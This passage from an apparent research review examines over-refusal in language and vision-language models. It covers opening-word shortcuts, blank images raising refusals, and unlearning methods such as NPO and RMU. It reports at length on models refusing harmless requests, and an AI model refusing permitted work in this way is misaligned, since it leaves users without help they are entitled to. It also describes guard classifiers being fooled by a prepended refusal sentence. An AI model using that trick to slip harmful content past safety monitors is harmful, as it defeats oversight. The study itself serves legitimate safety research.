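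This supports the idea that refusals spread to harmless wording because that wording never appears with an answer in the training data. It does not isolate the effect of the opening word, because a matched example shares its topic, details and phrasing with the harmful original and so breaks many correlations at once. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by keywords, which can miscount responses that decline in other words or apologize before helping.

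Changing only the replies in the training data can also reduce over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) prepared several versions of the replies to 256 harmful requests. Some versions began with a stock apology and refusal, then explained the danger. Others contained only the explanation. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four language models on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

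Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in XSTest after training on the full replies and 71% after training on explanations alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the reply raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60%.

Both versions used the same requests, with the same opening words and other surface features, so a skewed set of requests does not fully determine how much a model will over-refuse. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase encourages reliance on superficial cues. This may be because the phrase begins the reply to every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it from any feature those requests share, whereas an explanation has to fit the particular request. The finding may also apply to VLGuard, whose replies to harmful instructions combine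 a refusal with an explanation of the danger, but Kim and Kim tested only text and did not vary how the questions began.

### Sentence form in text-only models

Other experiments change either the form or the meaning of a text while keeping the other roughly constant. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect harmful requests. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in their training data. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test requests with harmless content, while keeping the grammar and length the same.

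With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier's accuracy on one set of requests fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, so it flagged about four-fifths of the now harmless sentences. When GPT-4o reworded those sentences and kept their harmless meaning, accuracy recovered to 96.0%, which shows that the classifier had relied heavily on sentence form. The researchers trained this classifier on top of the model, and the model's own refusals may depend on different information. Still, the result shows how easily training on harmful and harmless requests from separate sources can produce a rule about phrasing.

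Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, controlled the training data themselves to study links between sentence structure and subject domain, such as geography or creative works. They represented structure as a syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb and noun. In their synthetic dataset of 21,606 examples, each type of fact always came with the same template. For instance, facts about which country a place belongs to had one template, and facts about the genre of a work had another.

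They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on these examples, then tested each fact with its usual template and with one from another domain. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the facts correctly with the usual template and 51% with the template from another domain. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%, so the larger model was no more robust.

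Meaning had surprisingly little influence when the template was familiar. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer 93% of the time whether synonyms or antonyms replaced key words. But structure alone was not enough, since the rate fell to 13% when random words filled the same grammatical slots.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned. When asked to classify the sentiment of short messages, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with reworded in-domain templates and 48% with reworded cross-domain ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. These drops are harder to interpret than those in the fine-tuning experiment. Shaib and colleagues did not know exactly which templates each model had trained on with which examples, so they classed a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. That sorting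 partly explains the lower scores on close rewordings of the cross-domain templates. They also describe the GPT-4o results as speculative, because they could not confirm that the model had trained on the dataset.

Their last experiment measured refusals on 1,000 harmful requests, of which OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40%. They added standard instruction text from unrelated training tasks to the requests. Text from a reasoning task, placed before the request, cut refusals to 2.5%. The exact wording of text from a mathematics task raised refusals to 48.1% when placed before the request and 65.2% when placed after it, but some altered versions lowered them.

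The experiment shows that harmless surrounding text can strongly change how often a model refuses, in either direction. It provides weaker evidence that sentence structure is the cause. Replacing words in the reasoning text with synonyms in the same grammatical slots lowered refusals only to 35.7%, so most of the drop to 2.5% depended on the particular words. The added text also gave the model a second task, and a response to that task would have counted as a non-refusal even if it ignored the harmful request.

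## Refusal cues observed in released models

Chen and colleagues had access to LLaVA-1.5 before and after safety fine-tuning, and to the dataset used for it. For most released models, only the developer knows what the safety training contained, but outsiders can still change one feature of a request, keep everything else the same and count how many responses change.

*The Uncontrolled Variable*, the most thorough experiment of this kind, tests whether a model refuses a written request more often when an unrelated image is attached.

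### A blank image with a written request

The researchers sent each request twice, once as text alone and once with a plain white image. The text contained the whole request both times. Each test used one image file for all 100 requests, so the image contained no information about any particular request. The researchers added no safety filter of their own. Another model, gpt-5-mini, classified each response as a refusal or not.

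Each request is compared with itself, so the statistical test counts only requests whose outcome changed. If the image had no effect, a change from answer to refusal would be as likely as the reverse. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, 32 of 100 requests changed from an answer to a refusal and none changed back. If the image had no effect, the chance of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)³², or about one in two billion. Responses to both versions of each request were collected in the same batch, because hosted models can respond differently to identical requests even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

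They used three sets of harmless requests. The neutral set contains everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness. The borderline set comes from OR-Bench, whose requests sound toxic but are harmless. The topic-matched set comes from JailbreakBench and covers the same topics as that benchmark's harmful requests. The table gives refusal rates without and with the blank image.

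| Hosted model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

The image sharply raised refusals of borderline requests in three of the four models but had no clear effect on gemini-2.5-flash. Refusals of neutral requests hardly changed except with gemini-2.5-flash-lite, so the researchers describe the effect as a lower threshold for refusing rather than general caution.

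The researchers found that their borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because OR-Bench sorts its requests by category and they had used the first 100. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of ten categories. The refusal rate rose by 52.3 percentage points for claude-sonnet-4-6, 36.3 for gpt-4o-mini and 34.7 for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. It rose in all 30 combinations of model and category, and 26 of these increases remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

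### Length, wording and serving system

An image adds tokens to the input, but the extra length does not explain the increase in refusals. The researchers tested this by padding the text requests to Qwen3-VL-8B with neutral filler until they were as long as requests with a small, medium or large blank image. The model refused 54% of the unpadded requests. It refused 47%, 50% and 54% with filler, and 73%, 76% and 86% with blank images of matching length.

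Even when a system message mentioned an image in both conditions, attaching one raised refusals from 59% to 79%, so the word "image" doesn't explain the increase either, at least in this model. Twenty requests changed to a refusal and none changed the other way.

The cause might also be moderation software that a commercial host runs around the model. The researchers tested one open model, gemma-3-12b-it, both through a commercial host and on their own servers. Refusal rates differed between the two by at most three points in any condition, and the blank image raised them by seven points on both. But a seven-point effect is too small to show how much a host might contribute to an increase of 51 points.

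Qwen3-VL-8B provides better evidence on this point because the researchers ran it themselves, without moderation software. The blank image still raised borderline refusals by 28 to 32 points in three separate rounds. A large effect therefore doesn't require hosting software, although such software could still add to the effect in the hosted models.

The choice of judge mattered little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the stored responses from the ten-category test, the increases were 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points, close to the original figures.

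### Open models with and without the effect

The researchers tested seven open models on their own servers, again without and with a blank image. The table shows refusals of borderline harmless requests and, where they measured it, the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests.

| Open model | Borderline requests refused | ASR on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% → 83% | 2% → 1% |
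| Gemma-3-12B | 4% → 13% | not reported |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% → 80% | 2% → 2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 3% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often, while ASR rose for Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the image made those two models less safe. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful responses to 39 harmful requests that it had handled safely without the image, and no responses changed from harmful to safe. In one case, the model warned that the request was illegal before answering the text-only version, but answered without a warning when the image was included.

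The researchers scanned five open models and chose Qwen3-VL-8B because it showed the largest effect. Repeating the measurement guards against a chance result, but the results of the finer tests on this model may not hold for others. In the scan, a rough label for how much safety training a model had received did not predict the effect. Four of the five models had the same label, and their increases ranged from zero to 32 points.

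### Whether an attachment signals real risk

A model might have a good reason to be more careful when an image is present. If people attach images more often to harmful requests than to harmless ones, an attachment is evidence of harm. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm given an image = odds of harm without that information × P(image | harmful) / P(image | harmless)

Suppose harmful requests are five times as likely as harmless ones to come with an image. An image then raises the chance that a request is harmful from 0.1% to about 0.5% for a neutral request, but from 20% to 56% for a borderline one. It would be reasonable for a model to treat neutral requests the same with or without an image and to refuse many more borderline ones when an image is attached, which is roughly what the hosted models did.

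*The Uncontrolled Variable* could not measure how often real users attach images to harmful requests, so it tested a consequence of this explanation instead. A model that treats an attached image as a sign of risk should respond the same way to any uninformative image.

Two of the hosted models, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and claude-sonnet-4-6, failed this test. Gemini's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. An image containing a typed caption about a mountain landscape raised the refusal rate by 30 points for Gemini and 28 for Claude, compared with a blank image of the same size. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B had a refusal rate 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one.

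The caption result could reflect reasonable caution about pictures of text, even when a particular caption is innocent, because attackers do hide harmful instructions in such pictures, as in FigStep. The effects of colour and size are harder to justify this way, though the colour result is based on one black file and one white file.

GPT-4o-mini passed the test because its refusals rose by 25 to 33 points with each of the ten images tested, so the benign explanation remains possible for this model. The main evidence against that explanation is that a system message describing the image as a placeholder to ignore reduced the increase only from 30 points to 23.

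The same message unexpectedly affected gemini-2.5-flash, which had not reacted to the blank image alone. A follow-up test used text requests with no image and varied the system message. The model refused 14% of borderline requests without a system message, 24% when told to respond to the text, and 40% when also told that any attached file was a placeholder. Changing "file" to "image" made no real difference. The model seems to react to the claim that something is attached.

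### What the extra refusals prevent

A lower threshold for refusing should also stop some harmful answers. On OR-Bench's harmful requests, the blank image cut ASR from 18% to 0% for claude-sonnet-4-6, from 11% to 5% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite and from 6% to 1% for gpt-4o-mini. The drop for gpt-4o-mini involves only five requests and could be due to chance. ASR for gemini-2.5-flash went from 14% to 13%.

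The researchers also worked out how much worse a harmful answer would have to be than a needless refusal for this exchange to be worthwhile. If a fraction π of requests is harmful, the break-even factor is

k = [(1 − π) / π] × (rise in harmless requests refused / fall in harmful requests answered)

For claude-sonnet-4-6, with π at 1%, this gives 99 × 51/18, or about 280, so one harmful answer would have to be at least 280 times as bad as one needless refusal.

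That figure is probably too high for ordinary use because the calculation treats every harmless request as borderline, whereas Claude-sonnet-4-6 refused no more neutral requests with the image than without it. If one harmless request in twenty were borderline and the rest neutral, the factor would fall to about 14. The researchers do not say whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, since they did not measure how common harmful requests are or how severe the harm would be.

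### Requests for a location instead of an answer

Other features of a request's form can make models refuse less often. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compares harmful questions about images with versions that keep the same picture and purpose but ask the model to mark the answer with a point or a box. Robots and software agents can act directly on the coordinates of these marks.

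All five models tested refused requests for a location less often than requests in text form. On questions that invite a stereotype about people in a picture, claude-sonnet-4-6 refused 88.9% in text form and 40.9% in location form. The refusal rate fell from 88.8% to 15.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 86.1% to 0.6% for VisionReasoner-7B. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning supported refusing in 64.5% of the location requests.

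Models asked for a list of coordinates have no obvious way to refuse, so the researchers also told them they could refuse by returning dummy coordinates. This raised claude-sonnet-4-6's refusal rate on the stereotype questions to 67.8% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's to 11.8%. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to refuse in text, and that the training does not carry over to other kinds of output. If so, this would be a failure to generalise, like the response to "please" after training on SPA-VL, and not necessarily the result of a spurious correlation.

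### Harmless pictures that look dangerous

The blank-image study keeps the picture empty. Over-refusal benchmarks instead use pictures with content that might alarm a model.

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 300 harmless image–question pairs, 100 for each of three kinds of trigger. In "exaggerated risk", something in the picture looks dangerous but isn't, such as a model dinosaur in an exhibit. In "negated harm", the harm appears in a message against it, such as a poster against domestic violence. In "counterintuitive interpretation", the request is harmful only if the model reads it in an unlikely way. For example, a user shows a picture of a girl holding a parrot and asks whether it is safe to put "it" in a cage.

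Language models proposed the scenarios, and the researchers removed unnatural or harmful ones. Five outside reviewers then rated each remaining pair. For 9% of the pairs, most reviewers thought an AI could not answer without giving harmful content, so even a very good model might refuse a few.

In the original tests, human raters found that Claude 3 Opus refused 76.33% of the pairs through its website but only 30.67% through the programming interface. GPT-4o refused 2% and 8% respectively. Results for the same model name can therefore differ widely between the two, perhaps because a website adds its own instructions or filters. Li and colleagues also made harmful versions of their requests and found that models which refused more of these tended to refuse more harmless ones too. A lower threshold for refusing could produce that pattern without any particular shortcut.

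More recent papers still use the benchmark. Shayegani and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 15.3% of the harmless pairs and VisionReasoner-7B refused 2.3%. After their own safety fine-tuning, these rates rose to 24.7% and 13.0% for the version that refuses in plain text. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate stayed at 20% for exaggerated-risk pairs, but rose from 17% to 28% for negated-harm pairs and from 9% to 26% for counterintuitive pairs.

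*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) gives scores for three commercial models from 2024: 21.3% for GPT-4o, 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 34.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The GPT-4o score is more than twice the 8% in the original paper. Model versions and judges may differ between papers, so scores from different papers are a poor guide to which model refuses more. The judge alone can change a score substantially. In the original study, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 65.33% of the pairs according to human raters and 55% according to GPT-4V.

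*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) is a larger and more uniform test. Each picture shows a written instruction, either a harmful one or a harmless counterpart with similar wording, and the user asks only for a description of the image. The benchmark has 1,200 harmful instructions in 12 categories and 1,200 harmless ones. Each appears in an original picture and five altered versions, for a total of 14,400 pictures.

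In the ideal response, which the researchers call safe completion, the model describes the picture and warns about the harmful text without repeating it in detail. The table shows results for some of the 18 models on the original harmful pictures.

| Model | Refused | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 13.9% | 3.2% |
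| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout-17B | 70.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-5-Nano had the best safe-completion rate, at 12.9%. When the picture contained harmless instructions, 17 of the 18 models refused less than 2% of the time. LLaMA-4-Scout refused 12.7% of the time, mainly because it treated the text in the picture as an instruction to follow.

A refusal on this test is not always a mistake. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a response can count as both a refusal and a safe completion, and their human baseline scores 100% on both measures. Many of GPT-5-Nano's refusals may therefore be safe completions. GPT-4.1 refused about 70% of the time but almost never gave a safe completion, so few of its refusals can be safe completions.

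The harmful text also differs from irrelevant cues such as an opening word or a blank image, since a description might repeat it. The altered pictures come closer to a test for irrelevant cues. Adding visual noise to the background while keeping the text readable raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have included noisy images, but they cannot check this without access to that training.

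### Where the 95% refusal figure comes from

Shayegani and colleagues note that fine-tuning on VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on MOSSBench's harmless pairs from 21% to 95%, a far larger increase than their own fine-tuning caused. This is the sort of result one would expect if VLGuard's shortcuts affect newer models as they did LLaVA-1.5.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the figure in *SafeGRPO*, where they used VLGuard training as a baseline for their own method. They trained all the weights of the language model for three passes over the data and left the image encoder and projector unchanged. GPT-4o-mini judged the refusals. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter version went from 27% to 98.33%.

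The same paper shows that this training damaged the models' general ability as well as their judgement of harm. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score across five general tests fell from 77.98% to 16.94%. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, its score fell from 87.4% to 19.2%. That is well below what guessing would give, which suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model abandoning the required answer format and overfitting to the safety data.

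The refusals on MOSSBench may therefore be part of a general collapse. Training on VLGuard could be especially disruptive to a "Thinking" model because VLGuard's replies lack the written reasoning that such a model normally produces before it answers. Rong and colleagues also do not say whether they mixed ordinary examples into the training data. Zong and colleagues found that adding such examples when training LLaVA-1.5 removed most of the needless refusals caused by training on VLGuard alone.

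Training on similar requests does not always make a model refuse more harmless ones. Rong and colleagues built their training data partly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, with new safety labels from GPT-5. They rewarded the model for correctly judging the picture, the text and their combination, and then acting on that judgement, rather than giving it replies to imitate. The trained model refused 20% of MOSSBench's harmless pairs, slightly fewer than before training, and its average score on the general tests rose from 77.98% to 78.75%. The two approaches differ in data, labels and training method, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

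The 95% figure is good evidence that VLGuard training can go badly wrong on a newer model. It is little help in explaining why, because nobody reworded the MOSSBench questions to test whether their opening words affected the refusals.

### Safety classifiers and refusal wording

A related shortcut appears in guard models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that refusals in two public training sets were almost always labeled "unharmful", then tested whether guards had learned to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless.

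They added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses from a standard test set, leaving the harmful content in place. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences, one of which stated that Paris is the capital of France. The table gives the share of all harmful responses for which at least one added sentence changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

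| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard-7B initially recognised only 67.38% of the harmful responses, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. Repeated tries do not inflate its result, because the apology quoted above produced the full 37.72% by itself.

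The effect grew as the wording became a more complete refusal. "I cannot" changed 4.63% of WildGuard-7B's verdicts and "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.35%, while "fulfill your request" changed none. The guard was therefore responding to the meaning of a refusal, not just to extra text or particular words. This cue is more abstract than the first word of a question, but just as unreliable when harmful content follows the refusal.

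The two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it reacted barely more to refusal sentences than to the controls. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject. A guard trained on such data should be less likely to treat refusal wording as the main sign of safety.

This comparison links a public dataset to a shortcut more closely than the other studies of released models do, but it is not a causal test because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. The same weakness appeared in LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not disclosed the makeup of their training data. In LlamaGuard3-1B, a refusal sentence at the end of the response changed 39.09% of verdicts on a second test set.

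### From a cue back to its training data

Black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can show that a feature causes refusals, how large the effect is, and which kinds of request it affects. For example, Claude-sonnet-4-6 refused many more borderline requests when they came with a blank image but were otherwise unchanged. These tests cannot show that the feature was correlated with refusal in the training data, because different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour.

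A model might refuse more often when a prompt includes an image because its safety data paired images with refusals, because its developer deliberately trained it to be careful with images, or because its image encoder produces signals that happen to resemble those of unsafe content. These three causes would look the same to someone who sees only the model's outputs.

Access to the model's weights does not solve this problem. *The Uncontrolled Variable* compared three successive generations of one open model family on borderline requests. The blank image raised refusals by 8 points in Qwen2-VL-7B, by 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 28 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. The developer changed the image encoder, the pretraining data and the safety training together between the last two releases, so the researchers list safety training only as a possible cause.

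Tracing the cue to a dataset would require retraining on rebalanced data, the same kind of test that would settle the question for VLGuard. For a commercial model, only the developer could do this with the original data.

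## How unlearning works, and why it might avoid the shortcut

Rebalancing the training data would address the cause of the shortcut, but someone has to find the skewed cues first. Chen and colleagues avoid this step by leaving refusals out of the training targets. They use two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, which other researchers developed for text-only language models.

### What it means to unlearn data

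In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, which holds everything else. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone would remove that influence completely, so unlearning is usually defined relative to this retrained model. An unlearning method starts from the model trained on all the data and tries to reach the same result with much less computation.

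For a VLM, each example consists of an image, a prompt and a response. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, set three goals for the unlearned model. It should keep its performance on the retain set and its general ability to understand images and text, but be unable to recover or infer what was in the forget set. Their survey classes NPO and RMU among the methods that adjust all of a model's weights. Other methods change only the image encoder, update selected layers or intervene while the model is running.

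Chen and colleagues' use of unlearning does not fit the retraining definition, so success has to mean something other than matching a retrained model. Their forget set comes from the harmful requests in VLGuard, but the original LLaVA-1.5 never trained on VLGuard. Retraining it without those requests would produce the same model, which answers most harmful requests of this kind.

Unlearning starts from the original LLaVA-1.5, whose refusals did not depend on "share". The experiment therefore tests whether unlearning can make the model safer without creating the shortcut that supervised fine-tuning creates, not whether it can remove a shortcut the model already has.

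### Gradient ascent

The simplest unlearning method reverses ordinary training. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to input x, gradient ascent minimises

L = average over the forget set of log π(y | x)

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each response in the data more likely. Gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction, so the responses in the forget set become less likely. (The name refers to climbing the ordinary loss, which is the negative of L.)

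This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. The gradient also grows as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. In a simple classifier, the gradient with respect to that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. This factor is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, where the task is to forget some authors and remember the others. The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish, a result they call catastrophic collapse.

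### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO to slow this collapse. They adapted direct preference optimization, which compares a preferred response with a rejected one. A forget set supplies only unwanted responses, so they dropped the preferred response from the formula. The remaining loss is

L = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the response's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a positive number that the researchers choose. The loss is never negative, and it approaches zero as r does.

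The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, the new model is identical to the original, so r = 1 and w = 1. As a response becomes less likely, its weight shrinks. The table shows this for β = 0.6, the value Chen and colleagues used.

| Probability relative to the original model (r) | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO |
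|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.03 |

Once a response is a hundred times less likely than it was before unlearning, NPO gives its gradient about an eighth of the weight that gradient ascent does. A larger β makes this weight fall faster, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The weight falls sooner for long responses than the table may suggest, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 50-token response becomes 5% less likely, r is already 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and the weight is about 0.35. NPO's updates can therefore weaken after a fairly small change in each token's probability.

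Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, when the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set achieved meaningful forgetting while keeping most of the model's usefulness.

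### Representation misdirection for unlearning

RMU changes the model's internal activations, which in turn changes its output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and RMU as a method for removing some of that knowledge. An early version compared the model's activations when a prompt called it a novice at a hazardous subject with its activations when the prompt called it an expert. Training then moved the activations for hazardous texts in the direction from expert to novice.

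The later version, RMU, replaces the novice direction with a random one. Chen and colleagues write its loss as

ℓᵤ = average over the forget set of ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

M(x) stands for the activations that input x produces at chosen layers, v is a random vector and c sets its scale. For each harmful example x, training changes the weights to reduce the distance between M(x) and c·v. The later layers then receive activations that carry little information about the request, so the model has little to base a harmful answer on.

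Like NPO, RMU makes smaller updates as it succeeds, because its gradient is proportional to the remaining distance between the activations and c·v. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* that the two methods have much the same effect. They show that the random shift in RMU, if it is small, raises the model's expected loss on the forget set, which NPO raises directly. RMU's shifts need not be small, so the argument helps explain how the methods are related but does not prove that they are equivalent.

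The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested this with a related method on the language model Zephyr-7B. With one fixed vector, the model's score on the hazardous-knowledge test fell from 54.4 to 26.5, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. The method failed to unlearn when the vector changed at every step, which the paper attributes to successive updates cancelling each other out. RMU thus depends on giving all harmful examples a consistent target, which matters for whether the method is really free of labels.

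Chen and colleagues apply the RMU loss at layers 4, 5 and 6, with c = 10. Each example in their forget set pairs a harmful question with a harmful answer. They collected the original LLaVA models' responses to VLGuard's harmful queries and used Llama-2-13B-Chat to pick the most harmful response to each. For NPO, they use only the harmful question.

### The retain loss

Neither forgetting loss by itself protects the model's other abilities. Unlearning methods for language models therefore add a retain loss, which keeps behaviour on the retain set close to what it was. Chen and colleagues found that the usual retain losses were not enough for a VLM and often led to unstable training or even collapse, so they added ordinary fine-tuning:

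ℓᵣ = ℓ_ft + α · ℓ_mu

The term ℓ_ft is the cross-entropy loss from LLaVA's normal training. The term ℓ_mu depends on the unlearning method, and α is 1. The retain set mixes VLGuard's harmless questions and answers with LLaVA's ordinary fine-tuning data. In the full objective, the coefficient γ on ℓᵣ is 1.2 for RMU and 1.0 for NPO.

For RMU, ℓ_mu is the squared distance between the new and the original activations on retained examples. It is lowest when nothing has changed. The NPO version behaves differently:

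ℓ_mu = (2/β) · average over the retain set of log(1 + r^(−β))

This loss keeps falling as r rises above 1, so it rewards the model for making retained examples more likely than they originally were. The weight on each example's gradient shrinks at the same rate as in the forgetting loss. With β = 0.6, it is 1 at r = 1 and 0.40 once an example has become ten times as likely. NPO in this form makes retained examples more likely and forgotten ones less likely, whereas RMU changes the model's activations on the forgotten examples and is designed to preserve them on the retained ones.

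The retain loss can also improve forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on TOFU, the model came closer to one retrained without the forgotten authors. They suggest that the retain loss preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer, which leaves NPO to remove the particular facts. Raising the weight to 5 made forgetting worse.

### The argument that unlearning needs no labels

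Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut as a link between a word in the request and a safety label, which in VLGuard is a refusal. They argue that unlearning cannot form this link because it uses the harmful requests without their refusals, and they call the method "label-free".

The second premise is true of the training targets. Neither loss trains the model to write an apology, so the training never directly ties the word "share" to an apology. This may matter a good deal, since Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal in text-only models just by removing the stock refusal from the training replies.

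But the first premise covers only part of the problem, because VLGuard also links "what" to ordinary answers. Unlearning leaves out the refusals, but its ℓ_ft term is supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard's harmless pairs, most of which open with "what". A model could still learn from these pairs that a question beginning with "what" should get an answer.

The ordinary LLaVA data in the retain set should dilute this link, but dilution may not be enough. The shortcut appeared in LLaVA-1.5 after mixed fine-tuning, even though VLGuard was only about 0.3% of the data.

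### The forget set as a label

A more basic objection to the claim that unlearning uses no labels is that sorting examples into a forget set and a retain set is itself labeling. Chen and colleagues divide VLGuard into unsafe and safe queries, the same division that produced the skew in opening words. Within VLGuard, "share" therefore occurs only in the forget set, and "what" opens most retain-set queries.

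*Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, argues that because benchmarks test the forget set and the retain set separately, an algorithm can do well by acting as a classifier that tells the two apart. The paper illustrates this on TOFU with prompts that ask about two authors, one to forget and one to remember. Many algorithms that had succeeded on the standard tests struggled with these mixed queries.

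If a model can learn to distinguish the forget set from the retain set, it can use the opening word to do so. In the invented dataset discussed earlier, 800 of the 1,000 harmless queries open with "what", compared with 100 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful queries now make up the forget set and the harmless ones the retain set, so the opening word could be a strong cue for telling the sets apart.

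RMU trains the model to move the activations for a harmful query all the way to the random vector and to leave those for a harmless query where they are. Let t be the fraction of the distance to the random vector that a query's activations move. If all queries start at the same distance from the random vector and both sets count equally, the loss is proportional to (1 − t)² for a harmful query and t² for a harmless one. A model that ignores its input does best by moving all activations halfway, for an average loss of 0.25 on this scale.

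A model that uses only the first word can lower the average loss to about 0.126, roughly half of what it was. It reaches this minimum by moving the activations 1/9 of the way after "what", since 100 of the 900 queries that open with "what" are harmful, and 9/11 of the way after any other word. Using only the first word had a similar benefit in supervised fine-tuning, where it reduced cross-entropy by 40% on the same data.

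RMU could thus teach the model to scramble its activations when a query opens with "share". A harmless request might then get an off-topic or nonsensical reply rather than a refusal.

NPO may be exposed to the skew in a more direct way. Zhang and colleagues defined their loss on the probability of a response given a question, but Chen and colleagues' version uses only the question and writes its probability as π(x). Their description leaves some doubt about which output's probability the training lowers. If it is the probability of the question's own words, then

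log π(x) = log π(first word) + log π(second word | first word) + …

and the opening word has a term of its own. The forgetting loss would make "share" a less likely way to begin a question, while the retain loss would make "what" more likely. It's hard to predict how this would affect the model's replies.

This objection is based on the form of the losses, and nobody has yet shown that it holds in LLaVA-1.5. RMU may also depend less on the opening word than supervised fine-tuning does, because its training examples include a full harmful answer, which makes the dangerous content much more explicit. A model learning to refuse has to choose the start of its reply from the picture and the question alone, where the harm may be hard to see. In the simple model of training described earlier, the harm feature grew faster than the first-word feature when harm was clear enough, and the answers in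 RMU's forget set may make it clear enough.

### Evidence from text-only models

The closest evidence for the objection comes from Dang and colleagues, who studied how unlearned language models handle harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. They compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger word causes a chosen behaviour. In their account, the forgetting loss ties words in the forget set to the disrupted internal state, and those words then act as triggers wherever they appear.

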